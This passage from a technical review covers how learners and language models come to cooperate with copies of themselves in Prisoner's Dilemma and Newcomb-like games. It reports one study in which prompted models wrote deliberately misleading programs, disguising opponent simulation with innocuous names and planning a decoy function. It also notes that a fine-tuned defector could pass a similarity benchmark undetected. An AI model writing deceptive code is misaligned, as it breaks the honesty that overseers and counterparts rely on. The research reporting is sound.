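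Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) trains a second policy that chooses the agent's next policy. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS needs neither the opponent's learning rule nor second derivatives. In simple matrix games, however, it observes the opponent's current policy.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as a learning rule that decides how an agent should change its policy after each match. Once deployed, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has observed. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with this rule started from random policies and cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end. Agents whose rules came from separate training runs did about as well. The same rule exploited a naive learner, which by the end cooperated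 in 92.9% of rounds while the agent with the learned rule cooperated in only 16.4%.

Training therefore needs much less information than it did with LOLA. But Lee and colleagues did not test one-shot games, and their agents respond to what happened in the previous round. A one-shot game has no previous round, so agents would have to respond to a difference score or a prediction instead.

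## Learning from reward when the opponent is a copy

A LOLA learner has to know its opponent's parameters and how the opponent learns. A learner that plays against a copy of itself already has both, but in ordinary reinforcement learning it learns only from its payoffs. Whether it then learns to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma depends on whether the copy also changes when the learner tries a change to its policy.

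### One policy in both roles

Suppose a policy cooperates with probability c and meets a copy of itself. Both players then cooperate with probability c, and each expects

(1 − c) + G × c = 1 + (G − 1) × c.

The payoff rises with c at a rate of G − 1. With G = 3, increasing cooperation from 50% to 60% raises the payoff from 2 to 2.2.

If the copy is frozen at 50% while the learner moves to 60%, the learner's payoff falls from 2 to 1.9. The rate is now −1, as in the plain game. Both calculations use the same policy and payoffs, but only the first gradient includes the effect of changing the copy's policy along with the learner's.

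The table sorts some common ways of training by the gradient they follow.

| Training set-up | Who changes | Slope in c | Learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiate the payoff of two copies in their shared parameters (as in CCDR's first term) | Both | G − 1 | Cooperate |
| Change a policy, play it against a copy that has the same change, and keep the change if the payoff rises | Both | G − 1 | Cooperate |
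| Train against a frozen copy or an earlier version | One | −1 | Defect |
| Let one network play both roles and reinforce each action by that player's own payoff | One | −1 | Defect |
| The same, but reinforce each action by the two players' total payoff | Both | G − 1 | Cooperate |

The fourth row may be surprising, because both players share every parameter. It results from how policy-gradient methods estimate a slope from sampled games. They multiply a payoff by the rate at which the action's log probability changes with the parameter. For the one-parameter policy at c = 50%, this rate is +0.5 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. The table below shows this calculation for the four equally likely outcomes when G = 3.

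| Player 1, player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Credit to player 1's action | Credit to player 2's action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.5 |

The shared parameter determines both players' actions, so the true slope of player 1's payoff in that parameter is the last column. Standard methods use only the third column, which pushes the shared policy towards defection. They omit the fourth column, which is the benefit a learner gets from its copy's cooperation.

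Most multi-agent reinforcement learning does not account for the opponent being a copy of the learner. The actor-critic learners in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, for example, each maximise their own return and treat the other agents as part of the environment.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers study the same conflict in Newcomb's problem. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes it, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box or both. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone. But agents who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million, while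 those who take both usually get just $1,000.

Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem corresponds to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and the predictor's guess corresponds to the copy's action. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Brams and Lewis pointed out this resemblance in the 1970s.

With suitable payoffs, Newcomb's problem is identical to the dilemma against a copy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action the agent will randomly select. If the agent takes one box with probability c, taking one box earns 10c on average and taking both earns 5 + 10c. These are five times the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting against a copy when G = 2. The policy earns 5 + 5c on average, so the best policy is to always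 take one box, even though taking both earns 5 more under any fixed policy.

### What value-based learners can converge to

Bell and colleagues study this kind of problem in general as "Newcomblike decision processes", in which rewards can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action. One of their examples is a self-driving car that alternates at random between careful and aggressive driving. On careful days it has fewer accidents and takes only slightly longer, so careful driving looks better. But once many such cars are on the road and always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut them off. The car could not have learned this by alternating, because other drivers didn't know which style it was using that day.

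The learners are value-based, which means that they keep an estimate of the reward from each action and favour the action with the highest estimate. In a one-round game, Q-learning updates the estimate for the action just taken by

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward,

where α is the learning rate. A softmax policy turns these estimates into probabilities, and a "temperature" sets how often it chooses the worse action. Lowering the temperature during training makes the policy less random.

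The main theorem is that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's reward estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and that the learner eventually picks the action with the highest estimate almost all the time. The proof idea is that if the policy settled on an action worse than another, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference and the learner would stop choosing that action.

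Against an opponent that uses the same policy in a symmetric game, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only defection. The calculation is short. When both copies cooperate with probability c, cooperating earns Gc and defecting earns 1 + Gc. The difference is 1 at every c, so with accurate estimates a softmax policy at temperature T cooperates with probability

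1/(1 + e^(1/T)).

The learner cooperates 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, 12% at 0.5 and 0.7% at 0.2. With G = 3, its payoff falls from 1.54 to 1.01 over the same range. The learner has estimated the value of both actions correctly, but it never estimates what it would earn if it and its copy both became more cooperative.

Regret minimisation, another common learning scheme, fails for the same reason. It compares each payoff with what the other action would have earned against the same move by the opponent, and defection always earns 1 more.

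Bell and colleagues also tested problems where the best policy is ratifiable. In a variant of "Death in Damascus", an agent chooses which of two cities to flee to, and Death, who can predict the agent's policy, waits in one of them. The best policy randomises between the cities in a 2:1 ratio. Softmax learners reliably found it when the temperature fell slowly enough, so they can succeed on some problems where rewards depend on the policy.

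But Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners never converge in a version of Rock–Paper–Scissors where the opponent has the same action probabilities as the learner and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. Five runs fit the conjecture.

### When a value-based learner cooperates anyway

The theorem assumes that the learner keeps exploring both actions. Without this assumption, Bell and colleagues can prove only that all the actions a policy takes must be equally good, and any policy that always takes the same action meets that condition. A learner that happens to cooperate early and then stops exploring can therefore cooperate with its copy forever.

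Even with endless exploration, the theorem limits where the policy can settle, which is not quite the same as how often the learner cooperates. Suppose an ε-greedy learner estimates the value of each action by averaging all past rewards for it, and picks the action with the higher estimate except in rare random trials. Suppose also that G = 3 and that the learner and its copy currently cooperate. A random trial of defection earns 4. After a few such trials, the estimate for defection rises above 3, so both copies switch to defection. They then earn 1 each, which soon pulls the estimate back below 3, and they return to cooperation.

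Each trial adds 1 to defection's total relative to 3 and each round of mutual defection subtracts 2, so the learner needs only about one round of mutual defection to offset every two trials. As trials become rarer, the share of rounds in which it cooperates approaches 100%, although its policy keeps switching and never converges. Bell and colleagues' separate conditions on long-run action frequencies don't exclude this outcome. However, it depends on a lucky start, because a learner that begins by defecting earns 1 from defecting and 0 whenever it tries cooperation, so it keeps defecting.

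This cooperation comes from a kind of error in which the learner's estimate of the reward for defecting mixes rewards earned against a cooperating copy with rewards earned against a defecting one. A softmax learner that starts at a high temperature and cools slowly doesn't change its behavior in sudden jumps, and it gradually comes to defect.

### Schemes that learn to cooperate with copies

An agent learns to cooperate more dependably when it assigns values to policies instead of actions. For example, a learner might have 11 candidate policies, which cooperate 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the time. It plays each policy against a copy for many rounds and records the average payoff. With G = 3, the averages range from 1 for always defecting to 3 for always cooperating, so the learner chooses full cooperation. Like Q-learning, this method uses only the learner's own rewards, but each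 average measures the payoff when both players follow the same policy.

Bell and colleagues attribute this approach to Albert and Heiner, whose 2001 paper applied ideas from evolution to Newcomb's problem. Such learners converge to whichever of their policies earns the most when the environment responds to it. A later proposal in machine learning is to train a network to predict a policy's payoff from a description of the policy. Bell and colleagues note that this would avoid the problem in principle, but leave open how practical it is.

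Values attached to actions can also lead to cooperation if the copies' random choices are linked. If two copies share a random seed, both experiment with defection in the same round and both earn 1. Cooperation then earns G and defection 1, and Q-learning learns to cooperate. The link needn't be perfect. If the copy takes the same action with probability a, cooperating earns aG and defecting earns 1 + (1 − a)G, so cooperating is better when

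a > 1/2 + 1/(2G).

For G = 3, the copies have to match more than two thirds of the time. The usual dollar amounts in Newcomb's problem give G = 1,000, so the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. Bell and colleagues set this version aside because it reduces to an ordinary learning problem, and because an AI system can usually act so that others can predict only the probabilities of its actions.

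*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) applies similar ideas to deep-sea robots. Its two learners don't know the structure of the problem, treat it as a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and differ only in their probability of cooperating. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lists this approach among those that reach cooperation with an exact copy, along with a 2023 theory by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. In that theory, an agent tests hypotheses about what to do and follows those that deliver the high rewards they promise. A hypothesis that recommends cooperation and promises G delivers it if the copy follows the same recommendation whenever the agent tests the hypothesis.

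Another possibility is to change how the reward is calculated. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of the agent's action. Suppose the overseer has to score the action before seeing what the copy did. An overseer who takes the agent's action as evidence that the copy did the same would score cooperation 3 and defection 1. An overseer who thinks the copy cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does, would score them 1.5 and 2.5. The same agent would cooperate under the first overseer and defect under the second. Oesterheld's analysis starts from an agent that already has beliefs, so it doesn't cover how an agent would learn them.

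All of these schemes work because the reward they credit to cooperation is earned when the copy cooperates too. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that none of them models two policies that are similar but not identical.

### Agents that infer how similar they are

In the schemes above, the experimenter makes the opponent a copy of the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead considers agents that have to learn from experience whether the other player is like them.

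Each agent starts with a probability for every "universe" it might live in. A universe specifies the agent's own policy and everything else, including the other player's policy. After each round, the agent updates these probabilities on its own action as well as the other player's. To choose an action, it predicts what the other player will probably do given that the agent itself cooperates or defects, then takes the action with the higher expected payoff. An ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't update on its own action in this way, because it treats its choice as separate from the world it is learning about.

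One example in the paper shows how this leads to cooperation. Two agents play many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 2, but each cares only about its payoff in the current round. Earlier rounds therefore give each agent evidence about the other but no reason to reward or punish it. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same pool as its own.

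Let P be the agent's current probability that it faces a copy. A copy will do whatever the agent does, and an unrelated player's action has nothing to do with the agent's. So the other player is more likely to cooperate, by P, if the agent cooperates than if it defects. Cooperating costs 1 and brings an expected G × P, which makes it worthwhile when

P > 1/G.

This is the threshold from the first section again, with a belief about similarity in place of an actual reaction.

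P rises whenever the two agents act alike. Suppose both have defected for k rounds, and let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would do so. A pair of copies produces this history with probability m and a pair of unrelated policies with probability m², so Bayes' rule gives

P = α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

For illustration, suppose that 10% of the pool always defects and that each further round of defection rules out half of the rest. The table starts from α = 20%.

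| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | P | Choice when G = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 31% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.33 | 43% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.21 | 54% | Cooperate |

So the agents discover their similarity by defecting together. From the fourth round on they cooperate, and each matching action raises P further. If α is only 5%, P never rises above 35%, because unrelated policies that always defect remain a plausible explanation for the matching actions. The agents then defect forever when G = 2, but would start to cooperate after eight rounds if G were 3.

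### What the proofs assume

The paper proves more generally that such agents, in an endlessly repeated game, come arbitrarily close to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, since the agents that start from α = 5% and always defect also reach such an equilibrium. If an agent's beliefs about itself and about others are not linked at all, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the usual convergence towards Nash equilibrium applies.

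The case for expecting cooperation therefore depends on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that simplicity favours a large α, since describing two identical agents takes about half as many symbols as describing two different ones. The paper also proves that a prior which favours simple universes always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree. But that degree may be less than 1/G, and a real agent's prior depends on its training data, not on the length of the shortest program.

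The agents must also plan exactly and give some probability to the truth from the start. The second requirement is hard to meet when two agents model each other. If agent 1 widens its set of hypotheses to include agent 2's policy, its own best response may then fall outside agent 2's set, so agent 2 must widen its set too, and the problem can repeat. The paper proves that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about agents using the same predictor, but it is an idealised construction and not a practical algorithm.

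Another weakness is that once both agents always cooperate, neither finds out what would happen if it defected. In the single-round version, each agent is certain that both will cooperate, and believes that if it did defect, the other would too. Nothing in their play could contradict this belief. Bell and colleagues' learners would quickly get evidence against it, because a learner that defects at random, independently of its cooperating copy, earns G + 1. In the example with the table, where all policies are deterministic, a single round in which the agents acted differently would rule out the copy hypothesis, and they would defect from then on. Similarity inference therefore works best for agents that don't experiment independently.

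Simulations offer some support, since the foundation-model agents described earlier planned in this way and settled into stable cooperation. The repeated-game experiments in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* are less informative on this point, because while some agents predicted their own actions along with everyone else's, ordinary actor-critic agents, which don't predict their own actions, also learned to cooperate.

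### Whether a copy should cooperate

Whether it is rational for the agent to cooperate with its copy depends on the decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. The agent's choice has no effect on its copy's, so the theory recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action, so it recommends cooperating.

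Defenders of the causal view can add that cooperation isn't ratifiable, since an agent who had decided to cooperate would do better by defecting at the last moment. Philosophers disagree about whether being unratifiable counts against a decision. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the idea of treating exact copies as under an agent's full "logical control", which would favour cooperation without relying on evidence. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* says that both causal and evidential decision theory misdescribe the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

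If one principal chooses the policy for both players, as when a company's model meets another instance of itself, that choice causes both actions. The payoff is 1 + (G − 1)c, and causal and evidential decision theory both recommend c = 1, so the principal doesn't have to choose between them. The correct gradient for this principal runs through both roles.

The answer changes if two principals run identical policies but each controls only its own. The single-role gradient then applies, and either principal can gain 1 by fine-tuning its policy to defect, unless the other policy observes the change and responds to it.

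## Language models that are told about each other

Several recent studies examine what language models do when they are told about the other player. Almost all of them test models that companies had already trained for other purposes. The researchers did not train the models to cooperate, so the results can't show that a learner would discover cooperation from its payoffs.

### A similarity score in the prompt

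*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* put nine models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 2. The experimenters told each model to maximise its own points. They also said that the other agent had the same information and that its decision-making was X% similar to the model's own, meaning that the two reason alike when facing the same strategic problem. The model then chose a probability for each action. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, with ten samples per setting. In this part of the study, the experimenters made up the values of X rather than measuring similarity.

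When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it included a similarity score, the models' behavior varied widely.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none to full, which they reach at scores between 60% and 80% |
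| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Random at every score, rising slowly |

The models' written reasoning suggests why. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would take the same action, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. At a score of 40%, cooperating then earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and defecting earns 1. At 60%, cooperating earns 1.2. Under these assumptions, a model should switch to cooperating at 50%, a threshold that Gemini and Qwen both derived. GPT-5.4 mini argued instead that defection is dominant, so two players who reason alike will both defect. At a score of 80%, Claude Haiku used the first argument in some samples and the second in others.

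A second language model searched the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Personal payoff was prominent for every model, and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Models cited the symmetry between the players more often as the score rose, in up to 96% of the reasoning. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives a model's choice, but changing the payoffs gave independent support for these explanations. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference. Raising G to 5 or 10 should lower the switching point to 20% or 10%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully from scores of 10–30% upwards.

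### The equilibrium model behind the threshold

The paper formalises this reasoning with b, a player's belief about how likely the other is to make the same change of strategy. If both players cooperate with probability x and one of them considers changing to y, it expects

(1 − y) + G × [(1 − b)x + by].

This rises with y at a rate of Gb − 1, whatever x is. Full cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind when b is above 1/G, and full defection is the only one when b is below 1/G. This result is much stronger than the one for the difference game, where mutual defection always remains an equilibrium.

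The stronger result comes from a different assumption. In the difference game, a principal changes the score by submitting a more selfish policy. Here the score is a fixed line in the prompt, and the other player's action doesn't change if the model defects. Against a model that cooperates at 100%, a principal would get 3 instead of 2 by substituting an agent that always defects. The experiment therefore measures how willing models are to treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, as evidential decision theory recommends, but it doesn't show that principals would have a reason to keep such models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* presents the concept as a description of how models behave and leaves open whether an ideally rational agent would follow it.

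The model describes behavior less accurately when there are three players. In the paper's public goods game, each player can contribute one unit, the total grows by half, and the three share it equally. A contributor loses 0.5 and each of the others gains 0.5, so the model again puts the threshold at 50%. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, Gemma contributed only at a score of 100%, and Claude did not contribute at all. Only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% upwards. The paper notes that at a score of 50% there is only a 25% chance that both of the others follow. That is no reason to hold back, because with these payoffs only the expected number of contributors matters.

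### Where the score comes from

The researchers next told the models which test the score came from. Seven of the tests were published benchmarks, on subjects including expert knowledge, moral dilemmas, personality and Newcomb-like problems. The researchers built the other three. In one, models played this same dilemma, and the other two compared random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that had nothing to do with either model.

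The source of the score made little difference, although the prompt encouraged the models to consider its relevance. A high number next to the word "similar" was enough for several models to cooperate. Gemini and Claude did so when the score was based on matching coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random sequences as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%.

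The researchers also computed real scores for pairs of five models, using 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each score came either from a formula that compared the two models' answers or from one model, which rated the other without seeing its own answers. The models then played the dilemma knowing only the score. The table lists their average payoffs, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation.

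| Benchmark | Computed score | Rating from answers and explanations | Rating from answers only | Rating from explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Personality (TRAIT) | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

The last row shows the problem with letting models judge their similarity themselves. Their answers to the expert questions differed so much that the computed score led to almost complete defection. When they read each other's answers and explanations, they still rated themselves as similar and mostly cooperated. Apart from the computed scores on that benchmark, all scores fell between 62% and 99%. The models' own ratings also depended more on the rater than on the model being rated, so they gave limited information about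 the partner.

A principal could fine-tune a model to defect in this dilemma while answering the benchmark as before, so deviations could go undetected even if the benchmark score were accurate.

### Similarity inside the models

Similarity might also matter when models aren't told about it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of 23 open-weight models as they processed the same texts. Its similarity measure is high when texts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. All 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself, then played eight games.

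Four of the games involved cooperation. In a regression that allowed for each model's own tendencies, an increase in similarity from 0 to 1 raised correct answers in a word-guessing game by 88%. It raised earnings by 35% in a public goods game and 30% in a game about dividing a dollar, and it raised scores in a number-guessing game by 4.5%. The other four games were creative tasks, in which more similar pairs produced less varied output.

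Only the public goods game is a social dilemma. Each dollar a player contributes costs that player 35 cents and gives the other 65 cents, so G is about 1.9. The game lasts five rounds, and after each round the players see each other's choices and reasoning. Cooperation could therefore come from reciprocity, or from similar models understanding each other's explanations better. The second possibility fits the finding that similarity in the early layers had the strongest association with the results. Potter and colleagues take this finding as a sign that shared word meanings matter. Neither differences in general ability nor the gap between the two players' contributions accounted for the association.

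The study gives no evidence of conditional cooperation, because the models had no similarity score to respond to. The study's measure would probably work poorly as a score for the difference game, because fine-tuning a model to defect may not change how its early layers represent ordinary text.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a cruder signal, the opponent's name. Two models played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In every round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. For each point contributed, the contributor loses 0.2 points and the other player gains 0.8, so G is 4. Some prompts described the opponent as another AI agent, and others gave the opponent the model's own name. That name was false in the two-player games, where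 GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

The experimenters also told each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. In a second study they reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round and asking for reasoning before each choice. The table gives the change in average contribution, in points per round, when the prompt named the model itself as the opponent.

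| Model | Both collective, first study | Both selfish, first study | Both collective, second study | Both selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models that were given their own name as their opponent's contributed less under the collective prompt and more under the selfish one. The effects were much smaller in the second study, and three of the eight changed sign. Several things changed between the studies, so it isn't clear which mattered. Some of Sonnet's reasoning in the first study suggests that the reminders did. In one game it complained that this was the seventh reminder of the rules and of playing against "Claude Sonnet 4", and it took this as competitive framing.

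In a third study, four copies of the same model actually played together. A collective prompt combined with the model's own name led Sonnet to contribute up to about 2.5 points more, the opposite of its response in the two-player games. Long and Teplica found significant differences in only 7 of the 12 comparisons in this study. A model's name can affect play, but the direction of the effect depends on the model, the instructions and the number of players.

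A name may matter mainly for what it implies about the opponent's reasoning. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. That fits the way many models used the percentage score, and it might explain some of the inconsistency in the public goods games, where each model had to guess what its own name implied.

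### Models that write programs

Full transparency is hard for neural networks because each would have to read an opponent as large as itself. A language model can avoid this by writing a short program that plays in its place. The opposing program then reads a few dozen lines of text rather than billions of parameters. But the principal has to let the program play unaltered, and the program has to interpret its opponent without the model's help.

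Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They took 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines, and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% with nearly every name replaced by a meaningless string. So the models were mostly following the logic of the code. However, the test covers only one very simple opponent, and predicting how a program will respond to one's own program is harder.

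The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. After each of ten matches, each model could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Every program also received the opponent's current code as input. The researchers gave the models one of three aims: to maximise their score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so with deception where it helped.

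The programs largely reflected these aims. According to GPT-4o, which classified them, models given the cooperative prompt mostly defended against exploitation and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Models told simply to maximise their score both defended themselves and tried to exploit weaknesses. Models given the deceptive prompt tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. In one coin game, a model planned to simulate its opponent's next move while making its program look like a simple greedy rule. It proposed reusing the opponent's functions so that the code would look "harmless and familiar", and adding a decoy function. The finished program used innocuous names for the simulation but left out the decoy.

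Deception brought no large advantage over opponents, but cooperation did not reliably prevail when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate evolution. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on their initial mix. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over.

The most telling result for one-shot cooperation is that the programs came to make little use of the transparency. They read the opponent's code much less after the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs became simpler, and the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which support cooperation by responding to the opponent's earlier moves. A one-shot game has no earlier moves, so that support would disappear.

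A separate experiment came closer to the difference game. DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs meant to cooperate with others whose code was similar to their own, with no text agreed on beforehand. Over ten 20-round games, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. Two different programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would have defected throughout. But the prompt specified similarity-based cooperation and included suggestions to cooperate at first and to use tit-for-tat as a fallback, so the experiment shows that a model can carry out this design when asked.

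### Strategies in plain language

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each strategy is a short document in English instead of code. A language model acting as judge reads both players' documents and applies them. One player, the dictator, either splits an endowment of 60 equally or takes it all. Every pair of strategies plays twice, switching roles for the second game.

The payoff from receiving v is ln(1 + v), so an extra unit adds less for a player who already has a lot. Taking everything gives a payoff of ln 61, or 4.11, and taking half gives ln 31, or 3.43. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the other player's by 3.43. Over the two rounds this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with G of about 5.1. Decisions depend only on the documents, so one round's choice cannot affect the next. The table lists the nine strategies with their total payoffs against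 the whole pool, including themselves.

| Strategy | When it shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | The recipient cooperates, but not too generously | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient reciprocates cooperation | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
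| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | The recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

Always sharing and always taking are both weakly dominated, meaning some other strategy does at least as well against every opponent in the pool and better against at least one. Conditional strategies can still exploit others. The cooperation coalition takes from four strategies that share with it, because those four are too willing to share with others. The ranking of the top strategies means little, since changing a single decision can move a total by 0.68 or more and the top two totals differ by only 0.05.

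When Mirror meets Mirror, each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with the text. The same problem arises in the program game, where the proof-searching programs resolve it through Löb's theorem. Here the judge resolves it, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also chose sharing when Glass had them judge the pool again, and they agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. Glass therefore attributes the cooperative outcome to the judge rather than the strategy. A more suspicious judge could have both players take without contradicting Mirror's text. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as in the program game.

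### What else could explain the cooperation

The controls rule out general kindness as an explanation for the results with similarity scores, because the same models defected when nobody mentioned similarity. Several models also weren't just following a cue to cooperate with similar players, since they switched at lower scores when G was higher.

But the models could have learned this reasoning from text. Their training data probably include many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Newcomb's problem and tit-for-tat, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list such material as a possible influence on their programs. The coin game is a partial check because its strategies are less familiar, and the cooperative type did not survive in it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cites evaluations in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. This could reflect better reasoning,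 more exposure to the arguments or some other effect of training, and behavioral tests alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Instructions also had a large effect on which programs Kimi K2 wrote, and in Long and Teplica's first study they reversed the effect of a model's own name. Wording can affect cooperation even when the information stays the same. When the prompt gave the score as a percentage of difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating, while Gemini hardly changed. Three models cooperated to some extent when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but gave its value as unavailable.

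A more direct test would take a model that cooperates at high scores and train it further on its own payoffs in the one-shot game. If the score in the prompt stayed fixed during training, defecting would earn 1 more than cooperating in every game, and standard reinforcement learning would probably remove the cooperation, as it did in the repeated games of Piche and colleagues. Recomputing the score from the models' current behavior would give each principal a reason to keep its model cooperative. But training that credits each action only with the payoff from that game could still lead the model to defect, because the score is set before the model acts.
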